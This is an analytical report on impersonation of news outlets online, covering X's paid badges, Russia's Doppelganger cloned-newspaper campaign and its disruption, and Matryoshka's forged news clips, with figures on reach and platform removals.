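One good argument for selling badges is that under the old system Twitter decided who was notable, and a freelance reporter or a small local paper could easily fail that test. Another is that a fee makes fake accounts with badges more expensive. Someone running 10,000 spam accounts would have to pay about $80,000 a month to put a badge on each, and would leave a trail of payment cards and phone numbers. The European Commission accepted that a policy which reduced fake accounts might be "reasonable and even desirable", but not that this had been X's purpose.

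People who impersonate news outlets need far fewer accounts than spammers do. BloombergFeed was a single account. At $7.99 a month, 100 badges cost less than $10,000 a year. A former Twitter employee who had worked against state-backed attackers told the Commission that charging could deter some financially motivated spam, but that the sum was "trivial" for governments.

The fee does not seem to have put off fraudsters either. Xiao and colleagues found, in a dataset of 2.85 million accounts, that those promoting cryptocurrencies more commonly gained badges after the change. We should expect this if a badge is worth more to a swindler than it costs. Paying also gets an account higher placement in replies, where more people can see a fake customer-service account or a false news report. And X earns money from each badge, which gives it a reason not to check buyers too closely.

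### The account that posed as Sahar Emami

On 16 June 2025 Israel bombed the headquarters of Iran's state broadcaster while the presenter Sahar Emami was on air. She returned to the screen after the strike, and the footage went viral. The next day an X account in her name began posting. *An X account is impersonating an Iranian journalist* (Tuquero, 2025) describes the account's activity over the next two weeks.

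The account, which had a blue badge, asked people to follow it "for real ground realities and the latest updates" in a post that got three million views. Another post claimed, "this is my original and real account". By 1 July the account had more than 190,000 followers and 2,003 posts, or over 130 a day, an unlikely rate for a presenter working through a war.

Much of what it posted was false. A video of people building a missile was probably AI-generated, since a person's arm stretched unnaturally. Its clip of lightning striking a column of smoke, captioned "Israel", was also AI-generated, as was its footage of a district supposedly flattened by one Iranian missile. After an earthquake in Iran, it posted an old photograph taken elsewhere. It also claimed that American bombers had crossed Indian airspace to reach Iran. When users objected, it apologised, blamed Pakistani media and added,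 "I always verify from multiple sources". It left the original post up, and one follower replied that she should never apologise.

Many users asked X to suspend the account, but on 1 July it was still online. X's impersonation rules allow commentary accounts to use a real person's name to "discuss, satirize or share information", and this account had a commentary tag. By then its profile also included the words "not affiliated with Sahar Emami". Community Notes corrected some of its posts, but others had no warning.

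The exemption makes sense because it's hard to mock a politician without using their name. Early in the Commission's investigation, Germany's regulator told it that a few satirical accounts of German politicians had badges, all clearly marked as satire. But X's rule depends on the label, and the Emami account had the label while telling readers the opposite in its posts. People see posts in their feeds far more often than they read an account's biography.

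X's badge rules should have been a second obstacle, because they exclude accounts with "signs of being misleading or deceptive" and accounts that have recently changed their name or photo. The Emami account dated from October 2023 but had no visible posts before 17 June 2025, so its owner had very probably renamed it for the occasion. Either X's reviewers missed this or they considered the commentary tag sufficient.

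Other accounts used the same trick that month. *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) lists accounts called "Iran Updaes Commentary" [sic] and "Iran News Daily Commentary", neither of which had any link to the Iranian government or a credible source. Posts from accounts of this kind drew hundreds of thousands of views, sometimes millions. To comply fully with the Commission's order, X would only have to stop describing such accounts as verified, not remove them.

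### Other ways to vouch for an account

Meta also sells a badge on Facebook and Instagram, but the buyer must show a government photo ID. In September 2026 it added a free badge called Facebook Verified. In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, written for the British campaign group Clean Up The Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) take the free badge as proof that platforms can offer verification without charging. They still think the scheme falls short, and want Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to set standards for how robust such checks must be.

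Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, first verified accounts through web addresses. A newspaper can use its own domain as its account name after placing a short code in the domain's settings, which only the domain's owner can do. Bluesky's software checks the code automatically, so no employee has to decide who is notable. In April 2025 the company began giving out blue badges itself and let selected organisations, which it calls trusted verifiers, do the same. The New York Times, for example, can give badges to its own journalists.

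| Design | What the badge or name shows | How an impostor might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2009 to 2022 | Twitter confirmed the holder's identity | Fool or hack into a confirmed account |
| X Premium | The holder pays and has a phone number | Pay, and avoid an obvious copy of another badge holder |
| Meta's paid badge | The holder showed an identity document | Use a forged or borrowed document |
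| Bluesky domain name | The holder controls that web address | Register a lookalike domain |
| Bluesky trusted verifier | A named organisation vouches for the holder | Deceive the organisation |

An ID check would have been a serious obstacle to the Emami impostor, who would have needed a document in her name. Domain names are a better way to verify news outlets, because readers may already know a paper's address and anyone can compare it with the account's name. They offer less protection against people who already buy lookalike domains. The fake Euronews address behind the Péter Magyar story, for example, would also have worked as a Bluesky account name.

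Trusted verifiers are probably the best protection for individual reporters, since an employer knows who works for it. No design in the table keeps out an invented outlet, because its owner can register a domain in the outlet's name and prove that the account belongs to the outlet.

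## Doppelganger: cloned newspaper websites and seized domains

Doppelganger, the Russian campaign of copied newspaper websites, has four parts: the copied sites with their false articles, a hub site that republishes those articles, the posts and advertisements that attract readers, and the redirects between a post and the article. Governments, platforms and researchers have targeted every part, which has made the campaign harder to run but hasn't stopped it.

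### The copied newspapers

The research group EU DisinfoLab gave the campaign its name. Its report *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) identified copies of at least 17 news outlets, including Bild, The Guardian and the Italian agency ANSA. It lists 56 lookalike domains, 46 of them imitating German outlets and 13 imitating Der Spiegel alone. Most kept the outlet's name and changed only the ending. More than 1,500 endings are on sale, so no newspaper can register its name under all of them. A few domains misspelled the name, such as "blld" for Bild.

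The operators also copied Le Monde, Fox News and The Washington Post. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent asked a court for permission to seize 32 of the campaign's domains, describes a fake Post website that used the newspaper's layout and logo and had menu links to the real site. The fake site's articles carried the names and photographs of real journalists.

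*Doppelganger*, by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence operations, identifies one of these journalists as Loveday Morris. An article under her name predicted that the Democrats would cheat to win the 2024 election, with an AI-generated picture of Joe Biden losing a race to Donald Trump. Because the page pulled in real headlines from the Post, it also linked to a genuine report on Russian influence operations.

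The picture of the race was obviously not a photograph. The operators relied on the newspaper's design to persuade readers and used AI largely for illustrations and text. According to OpenAI's records, the operators had bought accounts to write and edit articles and comments.

Much of the early writing was poor. A fake Süddeutsche Zeitung article about a German family who had happily moved to Siberia ended by telling readers to open their fridges and notice how much less food was inside. Alaphilippe and colleagues thought some stories read like parody.

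The campaign also used its cloned sites to support one another. In July 2022 a fake version of the Ukrainian site RBC ran a poll asking people which country they would like to live in. Days later a video on a fake Bild page reported that 68 percent of Ukrainian respondents had chosen Russia. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that investigated the campaign's infrastructure, found that the results of similar polls on another fake Bild site were in the page's code before anyone voted, and that they added up to 95 percent.

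### RRN and the invented brands

The operators of the hub site, Reliable Recent News (RRN), republished articles from the cloned newspaper sites, often in several languages. On one day, the same article about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians, appeared in English on a fake Guardian, in Italian on a fake ANSA and in German on a fake Spiegel. It also appeared on RRN in six languages. Russian diplomatic missions in five countries linked to RRN on their Facebook pages, which they could hardly have done with a forged newspaper.

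Another Russian organisation, ANO Dialog, ran a group of invented outlets. Holy Land Herald was aimed at Jewish Americans and CropMarket Chronicles at farmers in Texas. MyPride looked like a site for LGBTQ readers but published headlines about "LGBTQIA+ propaganda" on television. An invented outlet has an advantage over a copied one because no real newspaper can complain about its trademark.

### From a post to the article

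Someone who typed the fake Post's address would see a blank page or an error. Only the full link to a particular article worked, and search engines generally didn't list the copies, so nearly every reader had to arrive through a link in a post, comment or advertisement.

The operators created their disposable Facebook pages in bulk, naming one batch with synonyms for "beautiful", such as "Winsome". According to EU DisinfoLab, Meta estimated that the operators had spent about $105,000 on advertisements by September 2022. Meta keeps a public archive of political advertisements, but many of the campaign's advertisements were never added because nobody had classified them as political. Alaphilippe and colleagues noticed this gap in 2022, and CeMAS (2024), a German research organisation, found operators still exploiting it two years later.

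On X, one group of accounts publishes posts and another spreads them. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) describes a January 2025 example in which an account posing as an Israeli linked to a fake article imitating the Israeli site Walla News. Within 15 hours, more than 300 accounts from the second group had pasted the post over 1,000 times in replies to strangers' posts about Bitcoin, American football and K-pop. The post received only about 8,000 views.

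The link in such a post leads to the article through a chain of throwaway web addresses. According to *Doppelgänger*, by the computer security company SentinelOne, the chain hides the destination and counts visitors. In 2022 the operators also filtered visitors by country, and people outside Germany who followed a link meant for Germans saw "Old Sultan", a Grimm fairy tale.

Meta mostly blocked redirect addresses rather than the cloned sites they led to. According to EU DisinfoLab, Meta had published more than 6,000 technical indicators for the campaign by August 2024, and 96 percent of them were redirect addresses.

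### The contractors

Alaphilippe and colleagues found that the makers of the fake videos had used computers set to Russian, one with its clock on Irkutsk time. But they declined to name a culprit and could not rule out that someone was framing Russia. In December 2022 Meta attributed the campaign to two Moscow companies: Social Design Agency, a public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns, and Struktura, which builds websites and information systems. According to the US Department of Justice, Ilya Gambashidze founded both, and they have adjacent buildings.

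The evidence in the FBI affidavit is much more specific:

- Gambashidze took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In several of them Sergei Kiriyenko, Vladimir Putin's deputy chief of staff, approved or rejected ideas.
- SDA had at least 27 translation invoices on which the file names matched headlines on the fake sites. One listed "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the fake Post published an article with almost the same title.
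- Someone had used the same device for an SDA employee's email and for the email account of an invented German outlet.

These are the prosecution's claims, and no trial has tested them, but some match what outsiders had already seen. Alaphilippe and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that RRN used to be called Reliable Russian News, and Gambashidze's notes from that July mention changing "Russian" to "Recent" in the name. The same notes record a decision to concentrate on Germany, which is consistent with the 46 German lookalikes. The documents tie SDA to the campaign more closely than they tie Struktura.

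### What exposure and sanctions changed

German journalists reported on the fake sites in August 2022 and EU DisinfoLab published its findings on 27 September, but the operators carried on. The FBI traced many of the domains to four fake customers of American domain sellers. By the summer of 2024 most of those domains were dead, some because the sellers or the companies that manage domain endings had taken them down, and others because nobody had renewed them. It is hard to tell how many of the domains taken down would have lapsed anyway.

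Exposure also led the operators to prepare backup web addresses. In July 2023 the French agency Viginum named RRN's original address, and a week later the operators leased another for $42.90 under a different fake customer name, RoyGeneral.

The European Union sanctioned SDA and Struktura in July 2023, and the United States did so in March 2024, but the operators could still buy services from American companies. On 1 July 2024 the operators renewed the spare RRN address with Namecheap, an American domain seller, for another $42.90. A company can only refuse a sanctioned customer that it recognises, and the operators paid in cryptocurrency under false names. The account behind Holy Land Herald was registered with the first name "holyland", the last name "herald", and an address in Kansas City, Missouri, with Germany listed as the country.

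The FBI's main legal ground for seizing the domains was US sanctions law, which prohibits paying for an American domain on behalf of a sanctioned person.

### Meta's removals and the hosting disclosures

Between May and August 2024 Meta removed more than 5,000 accounts and pages linked to the campaign. The Record's *Doppelgänger operation rushes to secure itself amid ongoing detections, German agency says* reports Meta's own assessment that it caught most of the advertisements before they ran or within hours. The operators had turned to copying outlets such as Cosmopolitan and The New Yorker, and Meta thought the quality of their work had declined.

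Meta was judging its own enforcement, but an internal SDA document partly supports its assessment. The document's writer noted that platforms were identifying and blocking the lookalike domains and RRN, and proposed responding with 60,000 comments a month, or about 2,000 a day, in France and Germany. Blocking must have hurt the campaign if the contractor needed such a laborious substitute. The account removals probably hurt less, because another SDA plan already called for "perishable" accounts.

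In July 2024 Qurium and the German journalism group Correctiv showed that the campaign was using servers and companies in at least ten European countries. The Bavarian domestic security service had been quietly watching the operators and saw them rush to back up their systems, apparently because they expected their hosts to cut them off. It also found that they worked Moscow office hours and took Russian holidays off. Correctiv complained that German authorities had known about the European servers but had not appeared to act.

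The disruption seems to have been short. In February 2025 DFRLab found part of the redirect layer on the servers of a Russian company registered in the United Arab Emirates.

### The seizure of 32 domains

On 4 September 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of the 32 domains in *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*. When a domain is seized, the company that sold it or the one that manages its ending must lock it and send visitors to an FBI notice. Every link to the site stops working at once, including links that pass through redirects.

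Thirteen of the 32 domains imitated real news outlets, and the other 19 were for RRN and other brands the operators had created. The FBI said Süddeutsche Zeitung seemed to have already taken over one of the 13. The list did not include two copies that the FBI considered live, one of the Daily Mail and one of the Baltic news site Delfi. The operators had moved both to domain sellers outside the United States.

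A month later, DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified 12 replacement sites, all created within a day of the seizure. They kept the old names and changed the endings. Eight of them can be matched with addresses on the FBI's list:

| Site | Its apparent subject | Seized ending | New ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRN | World news | .media | .so |
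| 50 States of Lie | American political scandals | .media | .cc and .so |
| Across the Line | Migration | .press | .cc |
| Artichoc | French pop culture | .io | .cc |
| Levinaigre | French scandals | .net | .so |
| UKRLM | The war in Ukraine | .info | .so |
| Warfare Insider | Military news | .us | .cc |
| Shadow Watch | Corruption and conspiracies | .us | .co |

The new sites had the same Google Analytics account numbers as the old ones, so the same people were almost certainly behind them. They also carried the old articles and published new ones at about the same rate as before. By 30 September RRN had more than 31,000 articles, counting each translation separately. Articles appeared in up to nine languages, so there may have been only about 3,500 different stories.

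Replacing a domain is cheap. At the $42.90 the operators paid for the spare RRN address, 32 new domains would cost about $1,373. But the seizure broke the links already in circulation, and X had suspended many of the accounts tied to the sites. DFRLab found no sign that the replacements were spreading widely on social media.

The eight sites in the table are all the operators' own brands. Cloned newspaper sites also returned, at other addresses. DFRLab's later study found fakes of Le Parisien, Le Point, Welt, Walla and the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel, none of them American. The seizure may have made American titles less attractive to copy, but the US election was also over by then.

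### What one post per account means for bans

DFRLab's later study is also the original source of a widely repeated count of 9,184 X accounts that published 10,066 posts between 12 December 2024 and 12 February 2025. Each post was a message with four captioned pictures. Only 882 of the posts were not an account's first, so at least 8,302 accounts, or 90 percent, published just one.

X had suspended 95 percent of these accounts by 21 February 2025. But if an account is meant to publish only one post, banning it afterward takes away nothing the operators still wanted. To disrupt the operation, X would have to stop the account from opening or catch its first post before the amplifiers reach it. Removing the post itself is still worthwhile because it prevents further views.

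Bans may also help explain the low number, since DFRLab noted that X banned many accounts soon after they began posting. An earlier sample makes this less likely to be the main reason. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* found 1,366 accounts that had published 1,366 posts in June 2024, one each. According to Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices*, X had suspended only about half of them by early September. The other half were free to post again, but none had within the sample, so the operators seem to have planned to use each account only once.

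X suspended a much larger share of the accounts in the later sample, but the operators kept replacing them, which they can do as long as new accounts are cheap to buy.

Bans matter more for accounts that operators mean to keep. The 300 or so amplifiers in the Walla News example averaged more than three replies each within 15 hours, so early bans would have prevented some of those replies. Reset Tech's *Verified Disinformation* describes a network of 530 accounts, which it considers a separate branch of Doppelganger, that made at least 16,000 posts in five months, or about 30 each. Prompt bans could have stopped most of those posts. Instead, the network doubled in size over the five months. Its operators had bought checkmarks to make the posts more visible, so X earned money from the network.

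Alliance4Europe's *The Masquerade Continues* identified 321 Polish-language Doppelganger posts on X between 11 April and 21 May 2025, around Poland's presidential election. It criticised X for failing to act and reported that Bluesky, a far smaller company, had acted effectively against the same operation.

### Whether the campaign has slowed

The fullest recent claim that Doppelganger is thriving comes from DomainTools, which sells domain registration data and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In March 2026 it analysed 48 domains and found that the operators had registered them in two bursts, in mid-2022 and in September 2024, just after the American seizure. It said about 60 percent of the domains imitated media outlets, but the names in its own appendix show 33 of 48, or nearly 70 percent. DomainTools concluded that enforcement had made the network more resilient.

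The 48 domains accumulated over four years, so their number is a poor measure of the campaign's size in 2026. Alaphilippe and colleagues listed 21 of them in 2022, and the FBI seized eight in 2024. Unknown people now own RRN's original address and use it to expose the operation. The dates are also consistent with a slowdown, since DomainTools reported no third burst after September 2024.

Its evidence is better for RRN, the hub, which had moved to a Turkish address and still showed signs of maintenance in 2025. It is unclear how many copied newspapers remain.

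Others have declared the campaign over too early. In November 2024 the European fact-checking network EDMO carried an article headlined "Doppelganger investigations bring Russian propaganda campaign to a halt". The period in which DFRLab counted 9,184 accounts began less than four weeks later. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* reported that the same pattern continued in 2025 against Germany, France, the United States and Ukraine. By then SDA was also using other methods, such as spreading images and videos with popular hashtags, so fewer fake newspapers would not necessarily mean less propaganda.

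### How many people read the articles

Alaphilippe and colleagues called Doppelganger sophisticated but unsuccessful. Most of the engagement they saw in 2022 was fake likes the operators had bought. Genuine users left mocking reviews on the Facebook pages, and one thanked the page's owner for the post and jokingly awarded a bonus of 800 rubles.

The best figures on readers come from the Bavarian security service, which obtained click data from two of the operators' servers. It counted 828,842 clicks across 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, an average of about 104 per campaign.

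| Country | Campaigns | Clicks | Clicks per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,250 | 250,061 | 111 |
| France | 2,245 | 249,481 | 111 |
| Ukraine | 1,339 | 148,777 | 111 |
| United States | 1,024 | 180,521 | 176 |

The total is about 55,000 clicks a month across all countries. It leaves out any other servers and the campaign's first year, so the real number was probably higher. But some clicks must have come from researchers, automated checks or people who closed the page immediately, and nobody has published data on how long visitors stayed.

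View counts on social media look larger but are harder to interpret. X recorded 4.66 million views for the 1,366 posts from June 2024, roughly 3,400 each, and some of the replies appeared to come from real people. But DFRLab found no notable genuine engagement with any of the four-picture posts in its later sample. It also found 24 TikTok accounts tied to a parallel operation called Undercut. They had more than eight million views but only 14,402 followers, and identical comments in Russian under unrelated videos suggested that the operators had inflated the numbers.

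An internal SDA document gives a more favorable account, opening with the claim that Western countries "are seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". As evidence, it lists 15 publications exposing the campaign, from Meta's threat reports to articles in The Washington Post. These show that investigators had noticed Doppelganger, but they don't show that voters believed it.

SDA also tracked public opinion to measure its success, but opinion on Ukraine or inflation changes for many reasons, and a contractor that depends on government money has an incentive to take credit for those changes. EU DisinfoLab recommends an article by Thomas Rid on how Russian propagandists build on excessive coverage of their supposed successes. Investigators have to describe an operation to stop it, but the contractor can then show their reports to its client.

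The campaign's clearest success with an audience was an Instagram account rather than a copied newspaper. PrideWave, which accompanied MyPride, posted memes, and some got more than 500,000 views and thousands of likes. Across The Ocean, the account for Holy Land Herald, got far less attention, and DFRLab thought this was because it didn't post memes.

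## Matryoshka: forged news clips under real broadcasters' logos

Matryoshka's operators specialise in forged news clips and post the same files on X, Telegram, Bluesky and TikTok. The clips play inside the post, so unlike Doppelganger's copied newspapers, they need no link or domain. The platform is usually the only company that can take them down.

According to Recorded Future (2024), AFP and the monitoring project Antibot4Navalny first described the Matryoshka (Russian for "nesting doll") campaign in January 2024, after finding "dozens or even hundreds" of fake accounts that sent French organisations false leads to check. That June, the Finnish software company CheckFirst identified more than 800 media and research organisations that the operators had targeted. It called the campaign Operation Overload, after the burden that checking false leads puts on fact-checkers.

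### Fifteen false seconds in a real report

In early January 2026, a fire killed 40 people at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana. Swiss authorities concluded within days that sparklers on champagne bottles had probably set fire to the ceiling's soundproofing by accident. Euronews published a short video about the identification of the victims, which forgers turned into a report about a murderous refugee. *Euronews journalists' voices stolen in fake anti-Ukraine videos* (Paternoster and Thomas, 2026) analyzes the forgery. The lengths in the table come from Olenin's *Russia spreading fake videos allegedly from global media to discredit Ukrainian refugees*, an article for the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

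| | Euronews's report | Forged clip |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 minute 16 seconds | About 1 minute 31 seconds |
| Title | "Swiss authorities identify all 40 victims of Swiss Alps bar fire" | "All victims of arson committed by a Ukrainian refugee have been identified" |
| Cause of the fire | Probably sparklers | Perhaps "jealousy-driven arson" by a bar employee, "Oleg K" |
| Pictures | Euronews's footage | The same footage, a social media video of the fire spreading, and a photograph of a 2019 gas explosion in Poland |
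| Narration | A Euronews reporter | Probably an AI copy of the reporter's voice |

Most of the clip is genuine, so a viewer who recognises the original footage has some reason to trust the rest. The forgers also prepared for viewers who had heard that the fire was an accident. According to the narration, investigators had rejected the arson theory, but new evidence "allowed investigators to revisit it". The suspect's shortened surname sounds like European court reporting and leaves journalists without a full name to look up.

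Euronews's fact-checkers traced the Polish photograph and compared the narration with a real recording of the reporter. The accent and rhythm were wrong, and the voice mispronounced the bar's name in a way no person would. The closing picture also did not match Euronews's graphics. The fact-checkers found no public report that any Ukrainian had been at the bar, and Swiss prosecutors were investigating only its two French owners, who deny wrongdoing.

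The forgers put even less work into a second clip. They took a Euronews report on state pensions that never mentioned Ukraine, kept its graphics, and replaced the narration with one blaming low pensions on spending for Ukrainian refugees.

Paternoster and Thomas do not attribute either clip to Matryoshka by name. They cite Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, which said the fire video was part of a Russian campaign of forged Western reports about refugees. The method matches Matryoshka's, but several Russian operations now use it.

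### From Telegram to X

Both clips appeared on a Telegram channel called Shaman Rahu, which had 34,861 subscribers. Its owner presents himself as a Russian-speaking blogger named Dmitry Valeryevich Kochetkov.

The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake (2026) used tracking software to follow a batch of forged clips about Ukrainian refugees in France. It found that Shaman Rahu and two other channels had launched them between 12 and 16 January, apparently together. People then spread the clips through comments and reposts in large Telegram groups. One clip, with Le Figaro's logo, described a refugee's sexual act beside Napoleon's sarcophagus. Another, with the Euronews logo, credited French intelligence with stopping 3,489 terrorist attacks, 83 percent of which supposedly involved Ukrainians.

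Russian speakers are probably the first audience for clips like these. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, leaves Telegram out of its measurements because Matryoshka's posts there often seem aimed at Russian speakers. A Russian reader who does not follow the French press may take the clip as proof that Europeans have had enough of Ukrainian refugees.

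On X, the operators have to fake an audience. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) found that all the likes and shares on the posts it reviewed arrived within a single minute, shortly after publication. The accounts responsible also promoted cryptocurrencies and pro-China messages, which suggests their owners rent them out to several customers. By the next quarter, according to ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), there was also a second bot network, whose accounts reposted once a minute for hours, which looks a little more like real interest.

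In early 2025, Matryoshka's operators posted a video falsely claiming that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. A well-known conspiracy account shared it, then other prominent accounts unconnected to the campaign did too, and the video got more than 4.2 million views. It was the only one of the 135 items in ISD's sample from that quarter that many real users noticed.

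In August 2026, during the NATO exercise Baltic Trust 26 in Latvia, X accounts posted a fake Euronews report that a Ukrainian soldier had shot three NATO servicemen dead and then killed himself. Paternoster (2026) reported in *Fake Euronews video invents deadly shooting by Ukrainian soldier at NATO exercise* that the video had more than two million views. But the Latvian armed forces, cited in a StopFake (2026) fact-check, noticed that the accounts spreading it got few likes or shares, even though some had large followings and verification badges. X may have shown the video to many people who scrolled past it, or much of the audience may have been automated. Nobody has published data that would settle this, and neither Euronews nor the Latvian armed forces named the campaign responsible.

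### Flooding the fact-checkers

Matryoshka's operators send their forgeries to fact-checkers. According to ISD, each post in its early 2025 sample tagged researchers, news organisations or other institutions. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a 2025 report written with the research group Reset Tech, recorded more than 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers since September 2024. It also logged nearly 600 distinct forged items over the same period, which misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

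ISD suggests that the operation aims to take up time researchers could spend on something more serious, and to prompt articles that make it look more influential. Those articles also introduce the false stories to people who had never heard them.

Showing that a shooting never happened takes more work than inventing one in a sentence. To check the NATO clip, Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, searched Euronews's site with two sets of keywords, went through its X and Facebook accounts by hand, searched Google News for other coverage, and then found the Latvian army's denial. Checking the fire clip also meant identifying an old photograph and comparing two recordings of a voice.

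Nobody has measured how much of newsrooms' and fact-checkers' time the operators have wasted. Seven hundred emails over less than a year, divided among hundreds of organisations, would not overwhelm any single newsroom, although CheckFirst could only record the emails it learned about. Fact-checkers can also ignore a tag on X. The burden probably falls mainly on the outlets whose names the forgers use most, because they can hardly ignore a false report with their own logo on it.

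The operators also impersonate the organizations that investigate them. In their posts about Moldova in the second quarter of 2025, Bellingcat was the name they used most often after Euronews. NewsGuard has counted 25 forgeries in its own name. *Russia's Latest Target*, a post by Maitland and Sadeghi in NewsGuard's newsletter, describes a fake that accused NewsGuard's editors of taking $150,000 to publish a report on Moldova.

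### What the counts measure

Researchers have counted different things, and some of their figures seem to conflict until their methods are compared.

For the first quarter of 2025, ISD searched X for the countries and subjects that Russian operations usually target, so it missed clips on other subjects. It also missed any that X removed before an analyst could record them. The 135 items it found were in ten languages and used the names or voices of 81 organisations. Branding from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle appeared in 15 videos, more than any other outlet's.

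In about 40 percent of the videos, the makers added AI-generated speech to what seemed to be real footage of an academic, reporter or police officer. They copied academics' voices about four times as often as anyone else's. According to ISD, this is because professors have authority but few viewers know what they sound like.

Three months later the operators had simplified their work. They falsely attributed 70 percent of their posts to media organisations, up from 50 percent, while only 7 percent impersonated individuals. The share of posts in English rose from 69 to 96 percent. Adding a logo to a video is presumably quicker than cloning a voice for each story, and posting mostly in English saves translation.

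In late May 2025, Matryoshka's operators also began posting on TikTok, where ISD identified more than 60 accounts by the end of June. More than half posed as Euronews staff, many with what looked like AI-generated portraits. Euronews (2025) found one account impersonating its former chief executive. One account in ISD's sample had nearly 300,000 views, but some others had more likes than views, which normally indicates bought likes.

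NewsGuard's count covers a longer period and three campaigns: Matryoshka, Storm-1516 and Doppelganger. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, published in September 2026, found 906 reports falsely credited to 163 real news outlets in 21 countries. Novaknown gives the totals for the outlets at the top of the list:

| Outlet | Forged reports |
|---|---|
| Euronews | 82 |
| Libération | 39 |
| BFM | 35 |
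| France 24 | 34 |
| BBC | 30 |
| Deutsche Welle | 28 |
| Le Parisien | 28 |

Four of the seven are French, and France has remained a target. In August 2026 Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) reported that at least three times in two weeks, Russian networks had spread false stories about possible candidates in the April 2027 presidential election, sometimes under the names of popular French outlets.

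NewsGuard also counted 421 forged reports in the first half of 2026, up from 44 in the first half of 2025, and announced its report with a headline about an 850 percent surge. According to Novaknown, it later dropped the headline and added an editor's note. In the note, NewsGuard says the figure "may have overstated the uptick in activity" because its searches in 2025 "were not as rigorous as they have been in 2026". *Relatório* (Cardoso, 2026), a 7 October article for the Portuguese news agency Lusa, still described an exponential increase since January.

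ISD's data suggest that NewsGuard's 2025 count of 44 forged reports, which was meant to cover three campaigns over six months, was much too low. If half of ISD's 135 items impersonated media organisations, one campaign produced about 67 forged reports on one platform in three months. The two organisations may define a forged report differently, but it still seems very unlikely that the true number was as low as 44.

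The 2026 figure is probably too low as well. According to *Russische Medienfälschungen*, Wannenmacher's (2026) article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, NewsGuard says that Matryoshka's operators post about a dozen fake videos a day. That would be about 2,200 in half a year, more than five times the 421 that NewsGuard counted. Wannenmacher adds that NewsGuard attributes the growth to AI, although the count does not show how many of the forgeries were made with it.

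The campaign may well have grown between 2025 and 2026, but nobody knows by how much. One comparison by the same observers points the other way. Antibot4Navalny recorded about 60 posts related to the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan, according to Euronews, compared with 190 for the 2024 Paris Games. But Paris was a bigger event in a country the operators particularly dislike, so the drop does not show that the campaign as a whole has shrunk.

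### Removals on four platforms

Because the operators post the same clips in several places, the campaign allows an unusually direct comparison of how platforms respond.

| Platform | What researchers found removed | What the operators did next |
|---|---|---|
| X | About 20 percent of sampled posts in early 2025, 73 percent in the next quarter | Still posting forged clips in August 2026 |
| Bluesky | Most accounts, by CheckFirst's count; over 90 percent of posts, by ISD's | Took over real people's accounts from April 2026 |
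| TikTok | Over 90 percent of posts | No later count |
| Telegram | No count | Kept it as the main distribution hub |

CheckFirst criticised X for acting on too little of the material. ISD's figures for early 2025 support this, but X then improved a great deal, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the campaign or because the crude bot networks set off its automatic systems. ISD could not tell which. The true removal rates were probably somewhat higher on every platform, since posts deleted before researchers found them are missing from the sample.

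None of these studies timed the removals, so it is unclear which platform was fastest. Speed matters because the bots deliver their likes in the first minutes, and a post removed after a month has already had most of its effect.

ISD gives the platforms some credit for Matryoshka's small audience, but judging by its own figures, they probably made only a modest difference. In early 2025, when about 80 percent of the sampled posts stayed up on X, one item in 135 found a large real audience. In the next quarter, when X removed most of the sampled posts, ISD saw no notable interest in those that remained. Most clips failed even when X left them up, and ISD noted that many of the stories were too extreme to convince anyone. It worries more about less extreme lies, such as an invented quotation from a European politician criticising Trump.

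The argument for removing clips is that it leaves fewer online for a famous account to find. An operator making a dozen clips a day can succeed even if nearly all of them are ignored. If one in 135 succeeded, there would be a hit about every 11 days. A single success is far too little evidence for that rate, but the calculation shows why the operators might prefer many bad clips to a few good ones. Occasionally a clip does spread widely. In July 2026, a fake edition of a Euronews programme, with an AI voice accusing Volodymyr Zelensky's parents of receiving $11 million, drew millions of views. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation attributed it to Matryoshka.

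The operators have changed their methods most on Bluesky. In January and February 2025, according to *Operation Overload*, a Clemson University study (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), they were opening accounts there in the names of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff. These people had not yet joined Bluesky, so there was no genuine account to compare with the fake. The accounts promoted right-wing German politics around that February's federal election.

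In April 2026, Matryoshka's operators started breaking into real people's Bluesky accounts. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that hundreds of accounts were hijacked, many belonging to journalists, academics and filmmakers. The intruders probably used passwords from earlier data leaks, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*. Clemson researchers identified the campaign as Matryoshka and linked it to Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger.

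Bluesky removed as many as a couple of thousand posts from stolen accounts but did not ban the accounts, since that would only have punished their owners, according to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026). A stolen account looks genuine to moderators and readers because it keeps its age, followers, history of ordinary posts and any verified name.

Bluesky's removals may have forced the operators to steal accounts. The order of events fits, but there is no direct evidence of the motive. ISD's Joseph Bodnar called hacking "a logical next step" for an operation with plenty of resources, and warned against overstating how many people it reached. Stealing an account takes more effort than opening a new one, and victims can stop the misuse by changing their password.

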